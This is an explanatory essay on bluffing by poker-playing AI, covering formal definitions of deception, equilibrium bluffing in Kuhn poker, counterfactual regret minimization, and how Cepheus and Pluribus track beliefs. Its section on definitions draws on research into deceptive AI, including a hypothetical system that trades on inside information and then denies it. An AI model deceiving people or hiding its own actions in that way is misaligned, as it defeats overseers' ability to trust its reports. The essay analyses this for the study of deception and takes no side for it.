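# Bluffing and belief manipulation by game-playing AI systems

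## What counts as bluffing, and what would it mean to represent an opponent's beliefs?

A bluff is an action that benefits the player mainly because someone in a stronger private position would also have taken it. In poker, a player bets a poor hand as if it were a good one, and an opponent with better cards folds. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that game theory's founding papers used poker to illustrate their concepts. Computer programs also bluff, including some that learned poker purely by playing against themselves. Similar behaviour appears in programs that negotiate and in language models that play party games with secret roles.

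In a hypothetical hand of Texas hold'em, where each player combines two private cards with five shared ones, a program and a professional reach the last betting round with $100 in the pot. The program has missed its flush draw and holds a worthless hand, while the professional holds a pair of tens. The program bets $100. The professional thinks for a while and folds, so the program wins the pot with the worse hand.

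To do this, the program needed its own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far as inputs. The professional folded because of a belief, roughly that a player who bets like this usually has better than a pair of tens. It is much less obvious that anything inside the program has to correspond to that belief, since a training reward that rises whenever opponents fold could produce the bet by itself.

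### The game theory

Poker is a hidden-information game, meaning that some player knows something another does not, in this case their private cards. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can distinguish. For example, it might specify betting half the time with a missed draw when no one has bet yet. The program's strategy cannot depend on the professional's cards, because the program has no access to them.

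A belief is the set of probabilities that a player assigns, or would rationally assign, to the hidden facts. Bayes' rule gives the change that an observed action should make:

P(hand | bet) = P(bet | hand) × P(hand) / P(bet)

In poker, a player's range is the set of hands they could hold, with the probability of each given the actions so far. Suppose that before the bet the program's range is 30% strong hands, which beat the tens, and 60% middling hands and 10% worthless hands, which lose to them. Suppose also that the program bets every strong or worthless hand and checks (declines to bet) every middling one. It then bets 40% of the time, and the probability that it has a strong hand when it bets is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. The bet therefore lowers the probability that the professional is ahead from 70% to 25%.

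The term P(bet | hand) in the formula is the program's strategy, so the professional must assume something about how the program plays to form a belief from its bet. Calling costs $100 and can win $200, which pays only if she is ahead more than a third of the time. With a 25% chance of being ahead, she loses $25 on average by calling, so folding is her best response, the strategy that earns the most against the other players' given strategies. If the program also bet a third of its middling hands, she would be ahead half the time when it bet, and calling would earn $50 on average.

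A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The invented pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because if the professional always folds her tens, the program does better by betting all its middling hands too. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to pick each option a third of the time. When two players compete for the same money and the rules favour neither, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the other does. Exploitation means departing from equilibrium to profit from a particular opponent's errors, such as by switching to Paper against somebody who always plays Rock. This is risky because the opponent can switch too.

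Programs often arrive at such strategies through self-play, in which a system trains by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The poker program that Brown and Sandholm describe learned without using human games. It started with random play and gradually shifted towards the actions that did better against its earlier versions. Beliefs help explain why a fold is rational, but equilibrium is a property of strategies, so two strategies stored as tables of numbers can be in equilibrium without representing any beliefs.

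### Functional and intentional definitions of deception

Philosophers have traditionally defined deceiving someone as intentionally causing that person to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that this leaves out most of the animal kingdom, since fireflies and butterflies mislead predators or prey without intending anything. Functional definitions don't require intention. Under these definitions, a sender deceives if its signal misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading the receiver. Requiring a benefit excludes accidents, as requiring intention did, because natural selection or training can keep a signal in use when misleading the receiver benefits the sender.

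The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave the best-known formal version in his book *Signals* (2010). He says a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one, and is deceptive if it misleads systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The invented bet easily qualifies. It raises the probability of a strong hand, the false state, from 30% to 75%, and costs the professional a pot she would have won.

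Fallis and Lewis accept the functional approach but think Skyrms's test counts too many signals as misleading. Their counterexample is a shell game with a ball under one of three cups. Turning over an empty cup raises the probability of each remaining cup, including the wrong one, from a third to a half, yet it misleads nobody. They propose instead that a signal misleads only when it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. Oddly, by this standard the poker bet makes the professional's beliefs more accurate. It rules out the middling hands and leaves the ratio of strong to worthless at three to one, so the probability of the true type of hand rises from 10% to 25%. But she cares about who has the better hand, and on that question the probability she assigns to the truth falls from 70% to 25%. Even a definition that ignores minds therefore has to specify which facts the receiver's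 beliefs are about.

Fireflies raise the same problem. A female of the genus *Photuris* copies the mating signal of another genus, lures the males and eats them. Fallis and Lewis conclude that once the mimicry has reached equilibrium, her signal means only that a female of one genus or the other is nearby, so it does not deceive. They accepted this conclusion reluctantly. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, offers a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead.

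The benefit clause is not straightforward either. In one of their games, the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would get 0 from full disclosure, which satisfies Skyrms's clause. But the sender would get 12 from an uninformative signal, so selection would eliminate the misleading one, and its appearance could be an accident. The important question is whether some process sustains the signal. In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez finds a different kind of problem with functional theories such as Skyrms's, which label some perfectly cooperative signalling as manipulative and deceptive.

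Writers on AI have tended to define deception functionally, by what the behaviour does. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts behaviour as deceptive if it induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that suit the system, regardless of what mental states the system has, if any. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that outputs alone are not enough to show deception, and gives the example of a system controlled by two coin flips. One flip decides whether it trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, even though the advantage of lying has no effect on its behaviour. Shkolnikov therefore asks whether a system's preference for a false report changes with what it stands to gain by misleading, and treats poker bluffing as an old baseline case of optimisation that does respond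 to this gain.

*Poker Arena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses both kinds of definition to score bluffs. It counts any bet, raise or all-in made after the first three shared cards are dealt as an attempted bluff if the hand's equity, its average share of the pot, is below 0.35. A second language model then judges whether the player meant the bet as a bluff, because a careless player can make the same bets.

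For the intentional side there is now a formal definition too. Francis Ward and three co-authors stated it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using causal models of games. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, summarise its conditions. A sender S deceives a target T about a proposition if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
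3. S does not believe that it is true.

Both "intentionally" and "believes" have behavioural meanings here. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true and would act differently on observing that it was false. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the plainest test for intention in a separate paper, *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They hold that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, but if only the car's destruction were guaranteed, he would still want to light it. He therefore intended to get the money but did not intend to destroy the car.

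The bluff passes the intention test. If the professional were certain to give up the pot after a check as well, checking the missed draw would be just as good as betting it, so the program bets to get the fold. With a strong hand, it makes the same bet to get a call. The professional also meets the condition on belief, in the required sense, because she folds as she would if she could see a strong hand and would call if she could see the missed draw. The last condition is harder to apply. Starace and colleagues read it as requiring that the algorithm would behave differently if the proposition were true. When betting, the program does not, and the bluff works because it bets strong and worthless hands alike. But if the professional raises, a sensible program folds the draw and continues with the strong hand.

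These conditions don't require S to contain a model of what T believes. S's intention concerns T's *decision*, and T only has to hold the false belief. The word "intentional" can misleadingly suggest that S must also represent T's mind. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the term "tactical" for deception closer to this, in which something acts because of the effect on another's mental state. Their example is a human poker player who bluffs and who would act differently with different beliefs about the opponent. They contrast this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining opens doors, and continuing to whine at a plainly sceptical owner would support this simpler explanation.

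Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) define deception differently in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*. They count any fixed strategy that a player could announce in advance, including its probabilities, as non-deceptive, so equilibrium bluffing is unpredictable but not deceptive. They study deception like that of a pool shark, who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money. Studying such deception, they argue, requires some model of what the opponent believes, and they assume the opponent takes past play as a guide to future play. But this model is part of the researchers' analysis, and a learning program might find the same sequence of moves by trial and error without modeling the opponent's beliefs.

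### Four grades of belief representation

"Representing a belief" can mean more than one thing. Smith and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour. They also note a stricter view, which requires an internal structure that reflects the content of the belief. The scale below follows the stricter view and is based on the quantities a system holds that track somebody's beliefs and affect its choice of action.

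1. No variable for any belief. The program is a table that lists action probabilities for each combination of its own cards, shared cards and past betting. The row for the missed draw favours a bet because bets from that row made money in training. Opponents' folds shaped the number, but no entry stands for what anyone thinks.
2. A belief about hidden facts. The program estimates the professional's range, say 50% one pair, 20% something better and 30% nothing. This tells it something about how often a bet will succeed. It is a belief about cards, however, and leaves out her view of the program's own hand.
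3. What an observer who knew the strategy would infer. The program applies Bayes' rule to itself, works out how often it would have reached this point with each possible hand, and arrives at 75% strong and 25% worthless. Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-player program, keeps track of probabilities of this kind. The observer is an ideal one, and the answer is the same whether the person across the table is a champion or has not looked up from her phone.
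4. A model of this particular opponent's beliefs. The program has just shown the professional three strong hands in a row, estimates that she now gives it 90% for another, and bluffs more often. Against someone who caught it bluffing ten minutes ago it bluffs less.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses the last grade in its definition of deception, under which a deceptive policy makes the victim think the deceiver is more likely to be some other type than its real one. The psychologists' term "theory of mind" also fits this grade most naturally. It means modelling what others believe or want, either to the first order ("she believes that I have a flush") or to the second ("she believes that I believe she is weak").

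The scale is meant to aid explanation. A higher grade does not mean stronger play, and real systems can fall between grades. For example, a program might record that this professional folds to 60% of large bets in the last round. That record is specific to her and useful for deciding when to bluff, but it describes her behavior, not her beliefs. A neural network might contain an internal quantity that correlates with the ideal observer's inference although nobody designed it to, and its choice of action might or might not depend on that quantity.

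### Belief models in training and in play

Developers can also use a belief model only during training and leave it out of the finished program. Suppose they calculate, throughout training, what each player should infer from every bet, use the results to improve the strategy, and then store only the final action probabilities. The finished program is a table of the simplest grade, even though belief calculations helped produce it. Another program might redo the calculation after every bet in a live game. Both programs could bet the missed draw with exactly the same probability.

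Smith and colleagues make a related point using image generators trained against a second network, which tries to tell their images from real ones. The generator tricks the second network in a sense, but this comes from its adaptation in training, not from any decision it makes when it runs.

The difference matters when something changes after training. If an opponent makes a bet of an unfamiliar size, a program that calculates during play can work out what follows, while one that relies on a table has to use the nearest entry. But calculating during play does not help by itself if the professional loses patience and starts calling every bet. A program that computes only what an ideal observer would infer gets the same answer as before and keeps bluffing. It needs some information about her in particular to stop.

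The timing also affects what we can say about intention. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test looks at whether a system adapts when an outcome no longer depends on its action. If the professional were guaranteed to give up the pot after a check during training, nothing in training would favour the bluff. If the same guarantee were introduced only after training, the finished table would still bet the missed draw. On this test, the aim of getting a fold can therefore be attributed to the training process and the table together, but not to the table alone.

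## Why does good play include bluffing, and how does a program find it without being told?

Bluffing was one of the first problems in game theory. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Émile Borel and John von Neumann both wanted a mathematical rationale for bluffing in poker. It also repeats von Neumann's remark that real life is made up of bluffs, small deceptions and guesses about what the other person will take one's intentions to be. In the mathematics that came out of the poker models, the right frequency of bluffs is the solution to a few equations about payoffs. Finding it doesn't require reasoning about what an opponent believes about one's intentions, although von Neumann's remark makes bluffing sound like that kind of reasoning. A program can get close to the right frequency by playing against itself, without anyone writing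 the equations down.

### Kuhn poker

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Harold Kuhn, 1950) describes a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, which later writers usually call the jack, queen and king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take one card. The first player either checks or bets one chip. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet one chip. A player facing a bet either calls by adding a chip or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The loser of each hand gives up one or two chips.

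Some decisions are obvious. A player facing a bet should always fold the jack, which cannot win, and always call with the king, which cannot lose. The first player gains nothing by betting with the queen, because an opponent with the jack will fold and an opponent with the king will call.

Suppose that the program from the earlier example acts first and the professional acts second. Kuhn found that the program has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, which differ only in one number, *a*, anywhere from 0 to 1/3:

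- bet the jack with probability *a*;
- bet the king with probability 3*a*;
- check the queen, and call a later bet with probability *a* + 1/3.

The professional has only one equilibrium strategy. After a check, she always bets with the king and bets with the jack a third of the time. After a bet, she always calls with the king and calls with the queen a third of the time.

When both players play this way, the program averages −1 chip with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and +7/6 with the king. It holds each card a third of the time, so it loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, whatever the value of *a*. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to act first.

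If *a* is 0, the program checks every card at its first turn, so the first player can avoid bluffing without doing any worse. The professional needs to bluff. If she never bet the jack, a program that adapted to her would fold its queen to every bet and break even with that card instead of losing a third of a chip. Even if she played her other cards as well as possible, she would lose 1/18 of a chip per hand against such a program, whereas she wins 1/18 when she bluffs.

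Whether good play includes bluffing depends on the rules. Kuhn also analyzed bets larger or smaller than the ante, the chip that each player puts in at the start. If the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, the first player never bluffs and the second player still does. If it is exactly twice the ante, neither player needs to bluff. A second player who bets two chips with the jack faces the king half the time and loses three chips. Even if the first player folds every queen, the bluff wins only one chip the other half of the time, so it loses one chip on average, the same as giving up.

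### How often to bluff

The ratio of one bluff to three strong bets comes from the professional's decision with the queen. Suppose the program has bet, and let *q* be the probability that it holds the jack. Folding costs her one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so on average it earns

2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 2

This equals −1, the result of folding, when *q* is 1/4. Since she holds the queen, the program was equally likely to get the jack or the king, so one bet in four comes from a jack if the program bets the king three times as often as the jack. The program cannot bet the king more than 100% of the time, so *a* cannot exceed 1/3.

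The program should make her indifferent between calling and folding the queen, because only a bluffing rate of one bet in four leaves both players with no reason to change. If fewer bets were bluffs, she would do best to fold the queen every time. The program would then do better by betting every jack, since this would lose half a chip on average instead of a whole one. If more bets were bluffs, she would call every time, each jack bet would lose two chips, and the program would do better to stop betting jacks.

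Her own calling rate follows from the program's decision with the jack. If she calls with the queen with probability *c*, betting the jack earns the program −1/2 − 3*c*/2 chips on average, counting the hands on which she has the king. Checking the jack earns −1, so the two are equal when *c* is 1/3. At equilibrium, then, the program's bluffs earn no more than giving up would. Bluffing benefits the program when it holds the king. A king bet would win one chip if she never called with the queen, but it wins 7/6 on average because she sometimes calls.

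The same reasoning works for any pot *P* and bet *b*. A caller risks *b* to win *P* + *b*, so she is indifferent when *q*(*P* + *b*) = (1 − *q*)*b*, which gives

*q* = *b* / (*P* + 2*b*)

In Kuhn poker the pot is 2 and the bet is 1, so 1/4 of bets should be bluffs. The share rises to 1/3 for a bet the size of the pot and 2/5 for a bet of twice the pot. It approaches 1/2 as the bet grows, because a caller who risks more relative to the pot must catch a bluff more often to break even.

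*The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, uses what it calls the Indifference Principle to derive this ratio for a last round of betting in which one player has either a certain winner or a certain loser. The other player should call with probability *P*/(*P* + *b*), however often the bettor gets a winner, unless the bettor has too few losing hands to reach the bluffing share. For Kuhn's pot and bet that probability is two thirds, which is also how often the professional calls there, always with the king and a third of the time with the queen. For a bet the size of the pot, the exception applies when the bettor holds the winner at least two thirds of the time. The bettor should then bet every hand, and the opponent should always fold.

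In the hand of Texas hold'em described earlier, the program bet $100 into a pot of $100, so a third of its bets should have been bluffs. Only a quarter were, which is why the professional could safely fold her tens every time. Strong hands made up 30% of the program's range, so it should have bluffed with another 15%. Only 10% of its range was worthless hands, so it would have had to bluff with some middling hands too.

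Von Neumann's model, which he published with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, shows which hands to bluff with. Each player antes one chip and gets a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand, and the first player may check or bet. Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* gives the solution for a pot-sized bet. The first player bets with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and checks the rest, and the second player calls with hands above 5/9. The bluffs, which are the hands below 1/9, make up a third of the bets, as the formula requires.

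The first player bluffs with the worst hands because all weak hands lose if the opponent calls, but a moderately weak hand wins some pots after a check. In Borel's earlier model, a player who does not bet has to fold, so a moderately weak hand cannot win without betting. The best hands to bluff with are then those just too weak to bet for value.

In von Neumann's solution, the player's hand alone determines whether they bluff, with no randomising. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, shows that this depends on having a single bet size. If the first player can choose among many sizes, that equilibrium no longer exists, and Norman gives one in which the player bluffs at random with low hands.

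### A correct belief that does not help

Suppose the professional knows the program's strategy exactly, perhaps because she has read its code. She holds the queen, and the program bets. She lowers her probability that it holds the jack from 50% to 25%, which is correct, since over many hands one in four such bets comes from a jack. Knowing this doesn't help her, because she loses one chip on average if she calls and one chip if she folds. She could do better only by seeing the program's card.

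On a hand where the program has the jack, the bet does mislead her, because it halves the probability that she gives to the truth. But three times as often the program has the king, and the bet then moves her towards the truth. Take the equilibrium in which *a* is 1/3, so that the program bets every king and a third of its jacks. After a bet, the average probability she gives to the card the program actually holds is

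3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625

After a check, the opponent is certain that the program has the jack. The program bets two thirds of the time, so over all hands, the average probability she assigns to the card it actually holds is 0.75. Without information from the betting, it would be 0.5. If the program bet every king and never a jack, she would always know the card and the average would be 1. By this measure, bluffing takes away half of what she would have learned from honest betting, but she still knows more than she did before the program acted.

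Equilibrium bluffing therefore withholds information. It creates false beliefs on particular hands, but not on average. The opponent starts out giving the jack a probability of 50%. Two thirds of the time she revises this to 25%, and a third of the time to 100%, so her average belief is still 50%. By Bayes' rule, no strategy can shift the average belief of an opponent who knows that strategy and reasons correctly. To shift it, the program would need an opponent who was wrong about how it plays, and profiting from such errors is a different task from playing an equilibrium.

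Whether the equilibrium bluff counts as deceptive therefore depends on the definition. Skyrms's definition applies to single hands, while Ahmadi and colleagues' applies to the whole strategy.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Kuhn solved his game with algebra. Programs for larger games usually use a self-play algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced CFR and tested it on poker. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than what the player actually did, with the opponent's play held fixed.

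Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain the idea with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player shows rock against paper and loses. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Under a rule called regret matching, the player next chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, ignoring any totals below zero. The player therefore chooses paper a third of the time, scissors two thirds of the time and rock never. Suppose the player then shows scissors and loses to rock. That adds 1 to rock's regret and 2 to paper's, so the totals for rock, paper and scissors become 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

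CFR applies this rule separately at every decision point, meaning every situation that a player can tell apart from the others. Kuhn poker has 12 of them. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Give all actions at each decision point the same probability, and set all regrets to zero.
2. For each action, calculate what it would earn if both players otherwise kept to their current strategies, and subtract what the current mixture of actions earns.
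3. Multiply the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to this decision point, and add the result to the action's total regret.
4. Use regret matching to set the new probabilities. If no total is above zero, make them equal again.
5. Add the strategy just played to a running average, and return to the second step.

The word "counterfactual" refers to the weighting in the third step, which leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach that point. This way the program keeps learning about situations that its current strategy avoids. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points, so a program can work on each point as a small, separate problem. It can calculate the results of actions that nobody took because,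 as Brown and Sandholm note, it has access to every player's strategy during training.

### The first bluffs in training

At the start of training on Kuhn poker, both players act at random. If the first player opens by betting with the jack, the opponent folds half the time and calls half the time, whatever card the opponent has. The bet wins one chip or loses two, for an average loss of half a chip.

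If the first player checks instead, the opponent checks half the time, and the first player loses one chip. The other half of the time the opponent bets, and the first player, who is still acting at random, either folds and loses one chip or calls and loses two, for an average of −1.5 chips. Checking therefore averages −1.25 chips overall.

The current mixture of betting and checking earns −0.875, so betting gets a regret of +0.375 and checking gets −0.375. In the second iteration, the program bets the jack every time. Payoffs alone have reinforced the bluff. The opponent has no belief about the first player's card at this stage and folds kings as often as jacks. Part of the bluff's advantage comes from the program's own bad play, since it hasn't yet learned to fold the jack after checking.

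The opponent's strategy changes in the same iteration. Against random bets, calling earned two chips with the king and broke even with the queen, while folding either card lost one. The opponent therefore calls with both cards from the second iteration on, and the jack bet loses two chips every time. The table shows the jack over four iterations of regret matching, with both players updating at the same time. The regrets are totals at the end of each iteration.

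| Iteration | Probability of betting the jack | Betting earns | Checking earns | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | +0.375 | +0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | +1 |
| 4 | 0% | −2 | −1 | −1.25 | +1 |

The first player eventually starts bluffing again. Once the first player stops betting the jack, every bet the opponent faces with a queen comes from a king, so calling always loses two chips, while folding loses one. The total regret for folding the queen rises until the opponent begins to fold it. When the opponent calls with the queen less than a third of the time, betting the jack earns more than checking it, and the total regret for betting it begins to climb again. Over these first four iterations, the first player bets the jack 47% of the time on average, still above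 the highest equilibrium value of 1/3. With more iterations, the average moves into the range between 0 and 1/3.

CFR's calculation contains something close to a belief, although nobody designed it to. When the opponent holds the queen and faces a bet, CFR weights the result of calling against a jack by how often the first player bets with a jack, and the result against a king by how often the first player bets with a king. Dividing each weight by their sum would give exactly the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to each card. CFR can skip this division because it compares calling and folding using the same weights.

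Because the program trains both players, the weights also contain what an observer who knew the first player's strategy would infer about its card. They affect the first player's decision only indirectly, through the payoffs that result when the opponent calls or folds. The finished strategy is a table with two probabilities for each of the 12 decision points. It doesn't include the weights or a variable for any belief, which makes it the simplest case on the four-grade scale.

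### What CFR guarantees

CFR returns the average of its strategies over all iterations. Neller and Lanctot call this the most often misunderstood point about the algorithm, since a reader would naturally expect the last strategy to be the best. The strategy in any single iteration can be far from equilibrium, as in the example of the jack. With a common variant of the regret-matching rule, play can cycle indefinitely, even in a game with three actions for each player. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that a modified rule settles on a single equilibrium in every two-player game that can be described by a table of payoffs and is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

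The standard guarantee for the average strategies also depends on the game being zero-sum. Suppose that after many iterations each player's average regret is at most some small number ε. Then the first player's best response to the opponent's average strategy would earn at most ε more than the first player earned on average during training, and the same holds for the second player. One player's earnings are the negative of the other's, so they cancel when the two bounds are added. The possible gains from leaving the pair of average strategies therefore total at most 2ε, which makes the pair close to an equilibrium.

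Zinkevich and colleagues also showed how quickly the regret must shrink. After *T* iterations a player's average regret is at most

Δ × *N* × √*A* / √*T*

where Δ is the range of possible payoffs, *N* is the number of that player's decision points and *A* is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker this comes to about 34/√*T*, so making the bound half as large takes four times as many iterations. To be certain of a regret below a hundredth of a chip, one would need about 11.5 million iterations.

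The method is often much faster in practice. In their own test, on a simplified version of two-player hold'em with 1.65 trillion states, the strategy was already close to unexploitable after the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. An opponent within the simplified game could win at most 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand from it, compared with the 750 thousandths lost by a player who always folds.

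The proof fails with more than two players, or when the players can gain or lose together, because the earnings no longer cancel. Brown and Sandholm list two guarantees that still hold in any finite game, though neither makes the result an equilibrium. Over the whole run, each player does on average as well as the best single fixed strategy would have done, and CFR stops using actions that are always worse than some alternative.

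An equilibrium is also less useful in such games. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the Lemonade Stand Game, several players each choose a point on a ring and try to be as far as possible from the others. Every even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player calculates a different one, their points will probably not be evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm's six-player poker program, Pluribus, used a variant of CFR that wasn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and it still beat professionals.

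### Cepheus

In January 2015, Bowling and three co-authors announced the method's largest early success: their program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of the bets and the number of raises. It was the first competitively played game with hidden information to be solved by computer. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In 1997, the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer had written that solving full-scale poker would probably never be possible.

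Cepheus used a version of the algorithm called CFR+, which resets an action's total regret to zero whenever it would go negative. In the table above, the total for betting the jack would stay at zero after the third iteration instead of sinking to −1.25, and the program would bet the jack again as soon as betting became the better choice. The computation ran for 1,579 iterations and took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines, or about 900 years on a single processor core. Bowling and colleagues also computed the average strategy, which is the one normally used, but it was easier to exploit than the current strategy, so Cepheus plays the current one.

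Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to its worst possible opponent than perfect play would. For Cepheus it was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game. To explain why they called the game "essentially" solved, Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Even if this player used the most damaging strategy against Cepheus and never made a mistake, the results would not distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player with 95% confidence. The solution also settled an old question by proving that the dealer has an advantage, worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game.

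Match results were a poor guide to exploitability. In 2008 an earlier program, Polaris, narrowly beat human professionals. An opponent playing the best counter-strategy would have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per game from Polaris, but Cepheus won only about 22. An equilibrium strategy gains when opponents make mistakes, but it isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses. Bowling and colleagues let website visitors play against Cepheus, and ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 games by their results in half of those games. Even the top fifth lost 87 thousandths per game in the other half, more than the 50 that professionals commonly hope to win from a weaker player.

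When Cepheus is the dealer, it almost never opens by just calling, which agrees with conventional advice. But when its opponent is the dealer and raises, Cepheus plays a wider range of hands than most people do, and it is much more likely to re-raise with a low pair such as threes or fours.

According to Li and Huang's *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026), CFR with this kind of reset was still the standard method for large hidden-information games in October 2026. Li and Huang studied why the method runs much faster, often 10 to 100 times, when the two players update in turn, so that the second responds to the strategy the first has just adopted. A popular explanation is that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a prediction of its next move.

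Li and Huang tested this in a family of small games by giving two versions of the algorithm the same kind of information about the first player's new strategy. One version used the information once, as a prediction, and then discarded it. The other added it permanently to the total regrets, as the usual method does, and ended between 5 and 154 times closer to equilibrium. In these games, at least, a one-step forecast of the opponent could not replace the accumulated record of which actions would have done better.

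## Do poker and Stratego programs represent what their opponents believe?

Cepheus plays limit hold'em from a stored strategy that covers every decision point, so it needs no beliefs during a game. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, so a complete strategy would be far too large to store. The programs that beat professionals at no-limit poker store a rougher strategy and improve on it during play by calculating probabilities for every player's hidden cards, including their own, which their opponents can't see.

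### The blueprint

Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-player program, works with a simplified version of the game. Players start each hand with $10,000 and can bet any whole number of dollars from $100 up. Because a $201 bet hardly differs from a $200 bet, Pluribus considers only one to 14 bet sizes at each decision point. It also groups similar hands and treats each group as a single hand, so it may not distinguish a nine-high straight from a ten-high one. Researchers call both simplifications abstraction. In the supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm count about 2.4 billion strategically different combinations of private and shared cards in the last betting round, which the stored strategy sorts into 200 groups.

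A form of CFR then computed a strategy, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, for the whole simplified game. On each iteration, it simulates one hand and checks what one player's other options would have earned, instead of working through every possible deal. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Early in training the program often entered the pot by just calling the big blind, but it gradually stopped doing this, in line with conventional advice. It also learned to open a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call. Players traditionally consider this a mistake, but Pluribus does it far more often than professionals do.

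Like Cepheus's table, the blueprint contains action probabilities and no variable for beliefs. Pluribus normally plays directly from it in the first of the four betting rounds. The blueprint is too coarse for later rounds. In the second round, one entry covers an average of 6,434 situations that a player could tell apart. From that round on, Pluribus uses search, computing a new and more detailed strategy for the situation it is in.

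### Why ordinary look-ahead fails

A chess program looks several moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it could reach and picks the move that leads to the best one. This works because a chess position has the same value however the players got there.

Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show how looking ahead can go wrong when information is hidden. In their example, one player chooses first and conceals the choice, and then the other player chooses. A program that moves first looks one move ahead and values each resulting position by assuming that the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy, which is each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors are then all worth zero, so always playing rock looks as good as anything else. But if the program always plays rock, the opponent can switch to paper, and rock is then worth −1. The value of having played rock therefore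 depends on how often the program would have played something else.

Pluribus deals with this partly by letting each player still in the hand choose among four strategies, or a mixture of them, for the rest of the game from the point where its search stops. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of folding, calling or raising by five, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the strategy under consideration is unbalanced, like always playing rock, the simulated opponents can switch to the strategy that exploits it. Pluribus needs these choices only in the first round and in second rounds that begin with more than two players. Otherwise it searches to the end of the hand.

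### The hands Pluribus does not hold

The choice of continuations solves only part of the problem, because how Pluribus should play one hand depends on how it would play all the others. If it bet only with the best possible hand, its opponents could fold every time it bet.

Pluribus keeps a list of 1,326 probabilities for every player, including itself, one for each possible pair of private cards. Each probability starts at 1/1326, and Pluribus updates them at the end of each betting round by Bayes' rule, using the probability that its own strategy would have taken the observed actions with each pair. Its search then works out what to do with every hand Pluribus could have, before the program picks the action for the hand it does have.

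The earlier example of the missed flush draw shows how this affects bluffing. A pot-sized bet calls for one bluff to every two strong hands. Strong hands made up 30% of the program's range, so it should have bet all of its worthless hands, which made up 10%, and some middling ones. If the earlier betting had left strong hands at only 10% of the range, it should have bet only half of the worthless ones. The right bluffing frequency for the same missed draw therefore depends on the other hands the program could have held.

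The probabilities for the other players' cards are beliefs about hidden facts, the second grade on the scale. The probabilities for Pluribus's own cards cannot be its own beliefs in the same sense, since the program receives those cards as input. They only make sense as somebody else's beliefs, and Brown and Sandholm describe them as the perspective of an outside observer. They belong to the third grade because they represent what someone who knew the strategy would infer. They also affect how Pluribus plays, because the search uses them to balance bluffs against strong bets.

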